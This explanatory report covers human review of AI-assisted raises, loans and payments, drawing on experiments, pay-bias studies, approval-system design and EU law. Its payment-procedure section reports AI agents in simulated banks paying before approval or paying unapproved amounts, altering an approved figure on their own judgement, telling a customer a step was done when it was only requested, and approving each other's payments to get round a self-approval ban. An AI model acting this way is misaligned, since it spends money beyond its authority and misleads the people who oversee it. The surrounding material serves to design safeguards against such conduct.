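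Twenty-seven experienced bankers each assessed ten loans. They rated each loan's risk on a seven-step scale and recommended whether to invest, then saw the AI's risk rating and could revise both answers. The researchers withheld the AI's own recommendation so that bankers had to think about the rating instead of copying a yes or no. They randomly chose one of each banker's initial answers and one of the final answers for payment, with €10 for a correct recommendation.

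The bankers moved only part of the way towards the AI's view. Their final risk ratings still differed from the AI's by almost one step on average, and 30% of their final recommendations disagreed with what the AI would have recommended.

The recommendations that 27 bankers made with the AI were about three percentage points less accurate than the AI's own, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). With so few bankers, the estimate is imprecise, and the reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly eight points worse to two points better. The result gives no sign that the bankers improved on the AI, and a moderate loss of accuracy is possible.

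Yang and colleagues then offered investments to customers in two branches and analysed the choices of 130 of them. Customers decided whether to invest in each of ten loans, received advice, and decided again. The advice came from the AI, from a banker working with the AI, or from a banker whose use of AI the researchers did not disclose. On four loans, all the advisers gave identical advice. Customers' final decisions matched that advice 79% of the time when it came from a banker working with the AI and 68% when it came from the AI alone.

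Customers did not follow a banker with AI significantly more than one who appeared to work alone, so they probably weren't motivated by a belief that people and AI do better together. A further online experiment suggested that they were influenced by emotional trust in a human adviser. Following the advice helped customers because seven of the ten recommendations were correct, whether they came from the AI or from bankers using it.

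The same trust could hide a poor review. If a borrower or employee accepts a decision more readily because a person approved it, the organisation may receive fewer complaints even if that person changed nothing. Yang and colleagues studied people taking investment advice, so we can only guess whether the effect extends to a refused loan or a small raise. Still, a fall in complaints after a company introduces human review is weak evidence that its decisions have improved.

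### Why people follow AI in one study and resist it in another

The experiments differ in several ways that could explain their results.

| | Gaudeul and colleagues | Wilson and colleagues | Yang and colleagues, bankers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | HR and banking professionals | Online participants | Experienced bankers |
| Options | Applicants who differed visibly | Four closely matched candidates and one unqualified | Loans with different risks |
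| View recorded before the AI's advice | General preferences | None | A judgement on each loan |
| Payment for good choices | Yes | No | Yes |
| Response to the AI | Weak | Strong | Partial |

The matched résumés are probably a large part of the explanation. When candidates seem equally good, reviewers can let the AI's advice decide without going against anything they believe. The Commission's professionals saw applicants who differed in education, income and interview score, and had already told the researchers which of these they cared about. Many would have had to act against their stated views to follow the AI.

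Deciding on a raise is often like choosing between the matched résumés, because the options are hard to tell apart. A manager may have firm reasons to give 3% instead of 8%, but few can explain why an employee deserves 3.1% and not 2.9%. The software's figure may therefore have the most influence when the difference is small.

What people know about the AI may also matter. Gaudeul and colleagues warned participants that the generic AI could discriminate. Wilson and colleagues told participants only that they wanted to see whether AI recommendations resembled people's choices and saved time. Their AI also never recommended the unqualified candidate, so it looked competent on the one thing participants could easily check. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which people lost confidence in algorithms because they tolerated fewer errors from algorithms than from other people.

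Better AI can make reviewers less attentive. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, describe an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when using a higher-quality AI. Dell'Acqua called this "falling asleep at the wheel". A company that upgrades its software may therefore need to retest its reviewers, even if they did well with the old version.

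Time pressure and expertise could also have contributed. The Washington participants had four minutes per vacancy. The German bankers had professional experience, and specialists such as doctors and judges tend to discount algorithmic advice. None of the three experiments varied enough of these conditions to show which mattered most.

One person can also show both tendencies. Gaudeul and colleagues cite several studies in which people relied on AI selectively, when it confirmed what they already thought. A loan officer who distrusts small restaurants might accept every refusal the AI recommends for them and override every approval. His overall override rate would look reasonable, even though the AI never changed his mind.

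### Recruiters who kept searching

Kaya and Bogers found a more encouraging pattern in ordinary work. They analysed 58,765 recruiting jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, from April 2023 to July 2025. For each job, the site's AI gave the recruiter a list of suitable candidates. The recruiter could look through the list or skip it, and could then search a database of more than 180,000 CVs.

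Kaya and Bogers compared how often suitable men and women appeared on lists of job candidates. Recruiters working without the AI's suggestions produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's. The fairest lists came from recruiters who first considered the AI's suggestions and then searched for more people themselves.

Recruiters chose when to use the AI, partly based on how difficult a job seemed and which industry it was in, so they may have used it for jobs where a balanced list was easier to find. One of the two researchers also works for Jobindex. The result is still hard to dismiss because it comes from a large dataset of real vacancies.

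Jobindex also hides candidates' names, photos, dates of birth and gender from recruiters, while the Commission's participants could see gender and nationality. This may explain why the Danish recruiters corrected some of the AI's bias and the Commission's participants added bias of their own. But Jobindex hid the information in every case, so we can't tell from the study how much difference hiding it made.

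### Justification and monitoring at one company

The best evidence on actual pay predates today's AI tools. Emilio Castilla's *Accounting for the Gap* (2015) covers performance-based raises at a large private company before and after new rules held managers accountable for them. The data include 8,898 employees in 1996–2003 and about 9,300 in 2005–2009.

Women, several ethnic minorities and employees born outside the United States had been receiving smaller raises than US-born White men with the same job, manager and performance score. In the summer of 2004, Castilla presented this finding to the chief executive and other senior staff, who introduced new procedures that November.

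One manager still rated each employee, and the head of the work unit set the raise, but the unit head now had to justify every amount on a form. A new committee monitored the raises and reported each year on their average and range at each performance level, for every unit and division. Top executives reviewed the reports, and unit heads received summary figures that let them compare their raises with those elsewhere in their division.

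The table shows how much less each group was paid than comparable US-born White men after a year's raise, as a share of salary. The left two columns cover 3,193 employees who worked at the company throughout. The right two cover employees whose managers were there both before and after the change.

| Group | Same employees, before | Same employees, after | Same managers, before | Same managers, after |
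|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Black employees | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Hispanic employees | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Born outside the US | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

Only the "before" figures are statistically significant. For a woman earning $60,000, the penalty fell from about $240 a year to $120. Castilla found no significant penalty for Asian American employees in either period.

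A penalty can lose statistical significance without changing in size, so Castilla also tested the difference between the two periods directly and found it significant in the full data (p < 0.001). Performance scores did not shift in favour of any group, so managers had not moved the bias from the raises into the ratings.

In the right-hand columns, which cover managers who stayed, the estimated penalties for Black and foreign-born employees grew slightly but lost statistical significance because the estimates became much less precise. For foreign-born employees, the standard error rose from 0.15 percentage points to about 5, so the analysis could not have detected even a large penalty. Castilla reads these results as consistent with the main finding, but they are weak support for the claim that the same managers changed their behaviour.

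The study also covered only one company and had no control group. Other events could have narrowed the gaps, including a recession near the end of the second period that may have left less money for unequal raises. The company introduced justification, monitoring and transparency together, so Castilla could not separate their effects. Managers may also have reacted to the news that a researcher had found them paying women and minorities less.

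The committee worked mainly through yearly reports, and Castilla's account of the procedures doesn't mention any power to veto a raise before the employee hears of it. The study is therefore better evidence for making managers justify their decisions and monitoring the results than for independent challenge before commitment. The form did come before each award, though, and a manager who has to explain a figure to a committee may choose it more carefully. According to Quartz, Castilla's research shows that managers weigh pay decisions more carefully when they know someone is responsible for checking them.

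Monitoring also suited the size of the problem, since a penalty of 0.4% of salary shows up only in averages.

Splitting the work between two managers doesn't by itself prevent unequal raises. Quartz describes earlier fieldwork by Castilla at a large service company where one manager rated performance and another used the rating to set pay. Women still received smaller raises than men with the same scores. The second manager was making a separate decision that nobody checked.

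Sometimes an employer can remove a decision instead of reviewing it. Castilla audited a large global company, also described by Quartz, where women received smaller merit bonuses than men who performed equally well. The gap arose because employees had to ask for the money and women asked far less often. It disappeared when the company paid every earned bonus automatically. Reviewing the requests more carefully would not have helped the women who never made one.

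### Managers who believe that pay is fair

Castilla and the sociologist Stephen Benard found that telling managers their company's pay system is fair could backfire, a risk for companies that might say so after introducing review. In three experiments, 445 people, most of them business students with management experience, read performance reviews and divided a $1,000 bonus pool among three employees. Two of the employees, Michael and Patricia, had equally good reviews, and the third had a lower score.

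In the first experiment, with 229 participants, those who read that the company rewarded performance fairly and based bonuses entirely on it gave Michael $46 more than Patricia on average. Those who read that the company evaluated employees regularly and left bonuses to the manager's discretion gave Patricia $51 more. The results were similar in a second experiment, where the third employee was a woman instead of a man. Michael received $34 more in one group, and Patricia received $47 more in the other.

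Castilla and Benard suggest that people who feel sure of their own fairness may check themselves less. But the mention of discretion may also have made the group that had not read about merit suspect that Patricia's rating was unfairly low and try to compensate. A third experiment, with 101 people, removed the mention of discretion. Patricia's advantage in that group fell to $2, which was not statistically significant, while Michael still received $46 more among those who had read about merit. The difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.16).

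The evidence that talk of merit increases bias is therefore less clear than the first result suggests, although participants who read about merit favoured Michael in all three experiments. None of the experiments used AI. If the effect is real, a vendor's promise of "objective" pay recommendations might make managers less careful in the same way, and an employer gains little by repeating that promise to them.

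### Which designs help

The Commission's experiment supports correcting the AI more strongly than it supports relying on people to resist its recommendations. When the researchers removed gender from the model, the average gender gap in choices disappeared, although participants could still override every recommendation. That result came from a small set of inputs, and a pay system with many more could still contain proxies for gender.

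Hiding protected characteristics from the reviewer as well is a reasonable next step, since the Commission's participants acted on what they could see. An analyst can judge whether a job title is current without knowing the employee's sex, but someone else must keep that information for tests across the whole batch. Quartz reports that Castilla thinks blind résumé screening is of limited use if a company adopts it before finding out where its own bias arises, and the same caution would apply to pay.

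Asking reviewers for their own judgement before they see the AI's figure should reduce anchoring, but these experiments don't show that it does. Yang and colleagues' bankers all worked in that order, so the researchers had no group that saw the AI's rating first. The practice does let an organisation measure the AI's influence. For numerical judgements, researchers often calculate the weight that a person gives to advice:

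weight = (final figure − initial figure) / (advice − initial figure).

The earlier manager had $66,000 in mind, saw the software's figure of $62,000 and offered $64,000. Her weight is (64 − 66) / (62 − 66), or 0.5, which means she moved halfway to the software's figure. The measure is undefined when the initial figure equals the advice. A high weight is bad only if the advice is worse than the manager's own judgement.

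People can also become defensive about an early judgement if they expect to justify it, as in the experiments by Tetlock and colleagues. An employer could reduce this risk by having the manager enter a private range, such as $64,000 to $67,000, and explain only the final offer.

The same experiments support making people justify themselves to someone whose views they don't know. In contrast, managers at the company Castilla studied knew that the committee wanted equal pay for equal performance. They could have pleased it by giving everyone nearly the same raise. They apparently didn't, since the advantage of top-rated employees over those with a middling score rose from 2.5% to 4.3% of salary. Oddly, employees with the second-lowest score also went from getting smaller raises than the middle group to getting larger ones. A committee with a known goal may be useful when that goal is right,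 but it is a poor way to find out whether managers would have reached the same figure independently.

Another advantage of the form is that managers had to fill it in for every award. Many approval systems ask for a written reason only when someone departs from the recommendation, so a tired manager can save five minutes by agreeing. None of these studies compared the two arrangements. Making agreement and disagreement take equal effort is not enough, because the Washington participants had to make a selection either way and still followed the AI. A simple version of the form would leave the pay field blank and require the manager to type a number and name one fact she checked, even if she enters the software's own 3%.

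Professionals in the Commission's study asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, recommends providing such guidance, but the experiment did not test any. Good guidance would probably limit overrides to cases where the AI lacked or misread information. For example, an analyst could increase a recommended 3% raise to 5% because the employee took over a colleague's work in January, which someone else can verify. A reason such as "strong attitude" is harder to accept. The professionals believed they were better than the AI at judging such soft qualities, but these judgements also leave the most room for personal preference.

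Taking an implicit association test before choosing candidates may help a little. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. The Washington participants who took it first made about 13% more selections that ran against stereotypes. The comparisons for individual groups were not statistically significant, and among Asian candidates the shift meant fewer selections for low-status jobs. This is too little evidence to make the test a main safeguard.

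The professionals also wanted to know whether their decisions had turned out well. EU Policy Lab recommends giving reviewers data on their performance and possible biases, which the experiment did not test either. In lending, reviewers may learn the outcome a year later, and only for approved loans. No later event, such as a default, would prove a raise wrong, so feedback on pay has to come from patterns across many decisions, as it did in the reports at Castilla's company. Suppose an analyst learns that he raised the software's figure for 24 of 200 men and 12 of 200 women. Each of those 36 changes may have had a good reason, but a gap that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if he treated both groups alike, and he would know which files to reopen.

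## How a required review works, step by step

Even when a reviewer judges a payment correctly, the company can still send a different one. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four AI models on tasks at a simulated bank, where they needed an employee's approval before moving certain sums. On nine of the tasks, the models moved money in 255 attempts, and in 41 of those they paid before anyone had approved or paid a different amount from the one approved. Grok 4.7 made no such mistakes. Gemini 4 Argon once sent $51,800 when the employee had approved only $43,650 and a revised request was still waiting for an answer.

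A required review therefore needs a procedure that links the reviewer's answer to whether the money is paid. The table shows the seven steps for the raise and the supplier payment from the earlier examples.

| Step | 3% raise | $20,000 supplier payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Freeze the proposal and its evidence | Save the figure with copies of the rating, job record and market rate | Save the payee, account and amount with the invoice, order and delivery note |
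| 2. Assign a reviewer | An analyst outside the manager's team | A clerk who did not write the agent's instructions |
| 3. Let the reviewer form a view | The analyst notes a range before he sees the 3% | The clerk looks up the supplier's account before she opens the invoice |
| 4. Record acceptance, amendment, refusal or referral | The analyst amends the raise to 5% | The clerk refers the payment to a fraud specialist because the account is new |
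| 5. Settle any disagreement | The head of department chooses between 3% and 5% | The treasurer decides after the specialist has phoned the supplier |
| 6. Check again at commitment | Compare the letter with the approved version and the remaining budget | Compare the payment with the approved version, the supplier's status and the spending limit |
| 7. Commit and record together | Issue the letter and save the decision | Release the payment and save the decision |

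### From the proposal to a decision

Freezing means nobody can alter the saved version. A correction creates a second version and leaves the first intact. The company needs copies of the evidence, not just links, because the HR database may show a different job title by the time somebody asks what the analyst saw.

Software should pick the reviewer, since a manager who can choose may pick whoever approves fastest. If AI agents do the reviewing, a ban on approving one's own requests is too weak. According to an analysis cited in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), agents can get around such a ban by routing requests through each other. Two agents could approve each other's payments, for example, so the company should bar such pairs from reviewing each other.

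*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the software that runs AI agents, recommends showing the reviewer the software's own warning before the agent's explanation. Giving each request its own identifier prevents a reviewer's answer from being applied to a request she never saw. In the safer of two designs the guide compares, a reviewer can refuse a request from a notification on a locked phone but can't approve it there.

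An analyst who changes 3% to 5% is proposing a new figure that nobody has checked. The head of department's decision may be enough of a check on a small change, but a large one should go to a second reviewer. Referring a case keeps it open and blocked while someone with the missing knowledge looks at it.

The company should name the decision-maker before any dispute arises, so that the manager can't choose someone who agrees with him. The decision-maker records both figures, her choice and her reason. She should be able to settle disputes about judgements, such as what the employee's work is worth, but not about facts that nobody has established, such as who owns a supplier's new bank account.

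### Why approval at review is not enough

Days may pass between the review and the commitment. In that time the company may withdraw the agent's authority to pay, evidence may go out of date, someone may edit the figure, or another payment may use up the same limit.

Mortgage lenders already guard against stale evidence. Fannie Mae's *Verbal Verification of Employment* (2026) generally requires American lenders that want to sell it their loans to confirm, within the 10 business days before the date of the loan note, that a salaried borrower still has her job. The check should happen "as late in the process as possible". If her employment has changed, the lender must fully reassess her ability to repay. The lender may also check after closing, as long as it does so before delivering the loan. A check at that point protects Fannie Mae, which has not yet bought the loan, but it comes after the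 lender has committed.

A supplier's status can change just as quickly. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that approves an invoice and then blocks the supplier. The agent's request looks exactly as it did when it was approved, so only a new check of the supplier's status will stop it.

Kurz, Alidemi and Schmidt (2026), in *Accountable AI Delegation in Banking*, model the gap with one payment of 60 units. The bank has already spent 20 units out of a cap of 100. It reviews the payment at time 0 and commits it at time 10. If *c* is the amount already spent, *v* the new payment and *B* the cap, the bank may pay only if

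*c* + *v* ≤ *B*.

At review, 20 + 60 = 80, so the payment fits. Now suppose the bank admits another payment of 30 at time 5.

| Time | Event | Already spent | Total if the bank also pays 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Review of the 60-unit payment | 20 | 80 |
| 5 | The bank admits a payment of 30 | 50 | 110 |
| 10 | Commitment | 50 | 110 |

If the payment software reuses the result from time 0, it releases the payment and exceeds the cap by 10 units. If it checks again at time 10, it holds the payment. The reviewer made no mistake, and the payment may still be a good one. Someone with the authority can raise the cap, or the proposer can submit a new version for 50 units.

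A late check can still fail if another check runs at the same time. Kurz and colleagues describe two payments of 40 units under a cap of 70, with nothing yet spent. If the software checks both payments before it records either, each appears to fit, and the bank pays 80. The software therefore has to check a payment and reserve the money for it in a single step, so that only 30 units remain when it checks the second payment.

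Their model also checks whether the bank could cover its losses if payments went wrong. Comparing total cover with total possible losses can give the wrong answer. Suppose an existing payment could lose 2 units and a new one 4. The bank has 2 units of general cover and 4 units of insurance that applies only to the existing payment. Total cover and total possible losses are both 6 units, but at most 2 units of cover are available for the new payment. When Kurz and colleagues replaced the detailed check with a comparison of totals, the software accepted 69 combinations, out of 576, in which the bank could not have covered every loss.

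One test of repeated checks used 144 histories of payments and insurance claims, many with a change before commitment. The full check allowed 21 releases and blocked 123. Software that reused the earlier state released 23 of the 123 blocked cases and wrongly blocked one of the other 21. Two programs that checked the current state made no errors by the same standard.

Kurz and colleagues constructed these cases, so 23 in 123 can't be used to estimate how often a live bank would make this mistake. They also wrote the standard they used to judge the programs, and the test could not reveal a flaw in that standard.

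Existing software has the same weakness, though. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, tested Agno, a framework for running AI agents, with simulated bank transfers. In one test, the user approved a transfer on the condition that a reserve stayed in the account, and another payment then broke that condition. Agno made the transfer anyway in all four cases with each of three models. In another test, it made transfers that the user had already cancelled, because it acted on the old approval before it processed the cancellation.

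### Approval of one version

Suppose a head of department approves a sheet of 3% raises for 40 employees who each earn $60,000, for a total of $72,000 a year. The next day, a manager opens the sheet to fix a job title and changes one raise from 3% to 8%. If the only record of approval is the word "approved" in the top row, payroll will pay that employee an extra $3,000 a year that the head of department never saw.

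A version-bound approval prevents this. When the head signs, the software calculates a fingerprint of the sheet and stores it with her approval. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. Payroll recalculates the code before issuing the letters. The two codes don't match, so payroll stops and shows her the one changed raise, which she can accept or refuse in a minute.

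Unfortunately, correcting a misspelt name also cancels the approval. A company can leave harmless fields, such as comments, out of the fingerprint. It has to choose them carefully, because someone may use a seemingly harmless field, such as job title, to calculate pay.

*AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for deploying AI agents, ties each approval of a bank payment to the customer, account, payee, amount, currency, date and any conditions. The customer checks these details in the bank's own interface instead of relying on the agent's summary.

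European payment law has a narrower version of this idea. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), the code that a payer generates to authenticate an online payment becomes invalid if the amount or payee changes. For a batch, however, the code need only match the total and the list of payees. It would remain valid if someone moved $3,000 from one employee's line to another's, so a payroll department should tie its own approval to each employee's amount. The regulation also lets banks exempt some secure corporate payment systems. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that the EU is close to adopting new payment laws, but most of their provisions will not apply until late 2028 or 2029.

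Strict matching can block a payment that is more accurate than the approved one. In one of Rupawalla's tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol had approval to pay off a truck loan with $33,973.81. The correct sum was $33,953.34, and the model paid that amount without asking again in five of eight attempts. Rupawalla counted all five as failures. The difference was only $20.47, but an agent that is allowed to correct an approved figure whenever it is confident will also do so when it is wrong. The employee could have avoided the problem by approving "the exact balance, up to $34,000".

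### How to store an approval and when to reuse it

Many systems keep approvals in an email or a log that the payment software never reads. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes making the approval a record that software must check before it takes an irreversible action. The record is kept in a ledger that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. It contains the evidence the reviewer saw, the reviewer's identity and credentials, the time, the version of the company's approval rules and a fingerprint of the approved item. If the reviewer edits the item, the record holds fingerprints of the original, the edit and the result, and only the result can go ahead.

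Before acting, the software checks four conditions:

1. The case went through the kind of review that its actual route required. A payment to a new account, for example, may need a different reviewer from a routine one.
2. The reviewer decided under the version of the rules, and the state of the ledger, that the system fixed when the case began.
3. The item is identical to the one the reviewer approved.
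4. If the system reused an old approval or applied an automatic rule, it met the conditions for doing so.

The second condition keeps the rules constant during a case. It does not show whether another payment has used up the budget, so a finance department would also need the current-state check that Kurz and colleagues describe.

The system may reuse an old approval only if the rules have not changed, the evidence is equivalent and the first reviewer's credentials are still good enough. It then writes a new record that points to the original decision. It cannot base one reused approval on another, which prevents long chains of copies from a single decision.

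Suppose a company pays $5,000 in office rent every month. The February invoice has a new date and number, so someone must decide which details have to match January's for the January approval to be reused. If the landlord, bank account, amount and lease must all match, reusing the approval saves a clerk some work. A fraudster who changes the bank account can get paid under January's approval if that detail is left out.

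Bindschaedler and colleagues used records of 271,035 past cases of code review, translation and writing assistance to estimate how much human review could be avoided by reusing earlier decisions. Reuse would have avoided 0.9% of the code reviews, 16.8% of the translation reviews and 72.0% of the decisions on writing suggestions. But the reused decision would have differed from the person's actual decision in about 4%, 32% and 38% of those cases, respectively. When an automatic rule also skipped review of short, low-risk translations, the result differed from the person's decision in roughly 63% of the additional cases where it skipped review.

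Two translators can disagree and both be right, so a different decision is not necessarily a better one. None of the cases involved pay or payments, and the records did not show whether the original reviewers' credentials were valid. The results still suggest that a company should test reuse on its own past approvals before it allows any payment without review.

### Whether the answer takes effect

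An approval system has to follow the reviewer's decision, whether it is to approve or deny. Deng and colleagues tested this with simulated retail tasks, such as cancelling an order. GPT-6.1-Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 completed 293 of 300 approved tasks and carried out none of the 300 denied actions.

The software around the models was less reliable. Deng and colleagues also tested 59 public workflows built with n8n, a tool for automating office tasks, and four of them acted after the reviewer chose "Reject". Three never checked the reviewer's answer, and the fourth followed the route for rejected cases but wrote "Approved" in the record. Another framework, CrewAI, sometimes failed to restart after a pause, and it never carried out 336 of the 672 approved actions in those tests. The researchers picked cases likely to expose faults, so these figures don't show how common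 such failures are. A company can check for these failures by approving one test payment, rejecting another and comparing both decisions with its bank's records.

The approval check is also useless if the agent can pay without passing through it. Both *AI-GRACE* and *Guarded Commits* therefore keep the password or key for the final action away from the agent. Only the software that checks the approval can use it.

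### Committing and recording together

If payment software sends $20,000 and crashes before recording the payment, it may send the money again when it restarts. If it records the payment first and crashes before sending it, the books show a payment that was never sent. Kurz and colleagues reduce this risk by using a single step in the bank's own database to count the payment against the cap and save the decision, so if either part fails, the database cancels both. *AI-GRACE* blocks new payments whenever the system cannot save a durable record.

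That single step cannot include another bank, which may receive an instruction without the sender knowing. *TrustBound* (2026) describes an AI travel agent that requests a $200 hotel payment and gets no reply. The business pauses the agent, but this does not recall the request, and the payment may go through minutes later. *TrustBound* has the payment service record every payment before it authorizes anyone to send it, so staff know which payments might still be on their way.

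Until they find out, the company should keep the $200 reserved. If it must try again, it should send the same identifying number so that a bank that supports this can recognise the repeat. Zhang and colleagues also make each approval work only once. Their system marks the approval as used before it sends an external payment. A crash between these two steps may delay the payment, but it will not leave an approval that the agent can reuse.

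Zhang and colleagues' system also checks what an action changed. For example, marking an invoice as paid might trigger an old database rule that sends a notification nobody approved. The system makes the changes provisionally, compares them with the approved ones and cancels everything if they differ. In tests across 206 business tasks, it blocked every incorrect change and allowed every correct one. This works inside a database, where software can still undo a change, but not for money that has reached another bank.

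A record should also distinguish actions that have been requested from actions that have been completed. In Rupawalla's truck sale, one agent told the customer that the bank had released its claim on the truck, when the agent had only asked another department to release it. For the raise, the HR system can produce the letter from the approved version and save the decision at the same time. Software can't help if the manager has already informally promised the employee 5%.

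### Holds and deadlines

A payment that fails a check goes on hold, and it can stay there indefinitely if nobody is responsible for it. Kurz and colleagues require every hold to have a named responsible person and a stand-in, a stated next permitted action, and deadlines for the review and for updating the customer. Each hold also needs an escalation route that accounts for the bank's cut-off time. Kurz and colleagues also point out that holding every payment would prevent all improper ones but would be useless to customers.

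Software products differ in what they do when nobody answers an approval request in time. Kentico's *Setting timeouts for automatic approving in advanced workflows* explains how to move a web page to the next step automatically. That is convenient for a website, but it would be dangerous for a bank transfer. According to Elastic's *Wait for approval*, a security workflow that gets no answer fails after 24 hours by default. The n8n documentation describes a setting that resumes a waiting workflow after a time limit. If the next step pays an invoice without checking for an answer, as in three of the workflows that Deng and colleagues tested, silence counts as approval, and a fraudster could exploit this by sending an invoice when nobody is likely to review it, such as on a Friday evening.

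When a review times out, most pay and payment decisions should go first to the stand-in and then to the decision-maker, and the money should stay where it is in the meantime. The last person in that chain has to be someone who is at work. Automatic refusal is safer, and *Right to History* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, treats a timeout as a rejection, but an employee shouldn't lose her raise because the analyst was ill. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* notes that automatic refusal makes the decision for the person, while waiting indefinitely stalls the work.

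A late answer should not be enough by itself to restart the payment. In *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026), the system checks everything again when a hold ends. For example, if the company withdrew the agent's authority on Tuesday, a missing delivery note that arrives on Wednesday does not release the payment.

British payment law gives an example of how to limit a hold. The government's summary of *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* explains that money must usually reach the payee's account by the end of the next business day. A payer's bank that has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone else may investigate for longer, up to four business days according to guidance from the FCA, the UK's financial regulator. Financial Institutions News' *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024) adds that the bank must form its suspicion by the end of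 the first business day after the order. It may delay the payment only for as long as it needs to decide. The bank therefore cannot use the extra days for routine checks.

### Urgent cases

Some payments cannot wait for the usual reviewer, such as when a supplier will stop deliveries that afternoon. The company can keep a second reviewer on call and limit the review to the most important check, which for a supplier payment is usually confirming the account by phone. It can also approve a small emergency limit in advance, say $5,000 a day to accounts it has paid before, and review those payments the next morning. New accounts should not qualify, because a fraudster can easily make a request sound urgent.

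Another option is to let the payment proceed while a person watches and can stop it. Kurz and colleagues give the condition under which this works:

detection + notification + assessment + stopping ≤ time left before commitment.

Suppose the software takes one minute to detect a problem and two to alert a clerk, who takes ten minutes to assess it and one to stop the payment. The total is 14 minutes, which is soon enough to stop a batch that leaves in an hour but too late for an instant payment. The ten minutes is a guess until the company times its clerks on a busy day.

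### What the procedure cannot do

None of these steps ensures that the reviewer judges well. If the clerk accepts a forged invoice, the system will save it, confirm that nobody has altered it since, and pay the thief the approved amount. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that a valid record does not show that the reviewer decided correctly.

The rules themselves may also be wrong. Kurz and colleagues let their software choose between ways of resolving a doubtful case, some quicker for the customer and others less work for the bank. When they reversed these two priorities in its instructions, the software followed the reversed instructions perfectly and chose a different route in 4 of 32 distinct situations. A reviewer who checked only whether it followed those instructions would have found no fault.

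A company can find out whether its reviewers are paying attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, and checking the quality of a sample of reviews. If a clerk approves 300 payments at an average of four seconds each, the agent is in effect working alone, even if the policy requires review. A low rejection rate alone is ambiguous, as was the one IBM reported for its managers.

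It also describes a more direct test, in which the company slips wrong proposals into the queue and blocks them from taking effect. If a clerk catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her estimated catch rate is 60%, as in the earlier break-even example, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. With 100 planted errors and the same catch rate, the margin would be about 10 percentage points either way.

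## When the law requires a human reviewer

Few laws require anything as thorough as the seven steps above. Laws on automated decisions mostly let people ask for a human review after a decision has taken effect. They seldom require an organisation to involve anyone beforehand, and where they do, that person can be the manager who asked the software for a figure.

These laws also protect individuals, so they leave out much of what a finance department does. If an AI agent pays another company $20,000 without a human check, the payment may violate the payer's own rules but generally not these laws.

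### Article 22 of the GDPR

The EU's main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It covers solely automated decisions, meaning those made without meaningful human involvement. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the article applies when a decision concerns an individual, rests solely on automated processing, and has a legal effect on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

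The automatic refusal of an online loan application is the standard example. Pay decisions are less clear. Software that cuts an agreed salary changes what the employer owes, which is a legal effect. But a raise of 2.9% instead of 3% costs an employee on $60,000 only $60 a year, and a court might not find that significant. The test in Article 22 is the effect on each person, so the article could fail to cover the earlier example of bias in raises, which cost each woman only $120 a year.

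An organisation may still let software decide, but only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A lender with thousands of small applications a day can at least argue that automation is necessary, but an employer whose managers set everyone's pay by hand last year would struggle to. Consent rarely helps employers either, because European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse.

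An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. It normally has a month to respond to such a request. If a law authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, these may include human intervention.

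The exceptions therefore determine when the review happens. If an exception applies, the software can refuse a loan, and a person need only review the refusal if the applicant objects. Otherwise, a person must take a real part in the decision before it takes effect. The organisation cannot wait for an objection because, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains, the EU's highest court treats Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

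The article may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise text among member states did not include the change. The member states agreed their position on the wider reform on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations will start once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. The original Article 22 applies until the two sides reach a deal.

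### SCHUFA and the score that decides

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay and sells the scores to lenders. A lender turned down an applicant, known in court as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms and argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

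In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing a credit score can itself be the automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behaved. According to the law firm TLT's summary, a poor score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

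The court was also concerned about a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, an applicant could ask the lender about the score, but the lender could not explain it because it had not calculated it. SCHUFA could explain the score but would have no duty to do so.

The judges set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants below a cut-off probably relies on it strongly, while a bank that checks those applicants' income and existing debts and refuses 60 probably does not. Many lenders will fall between the two.

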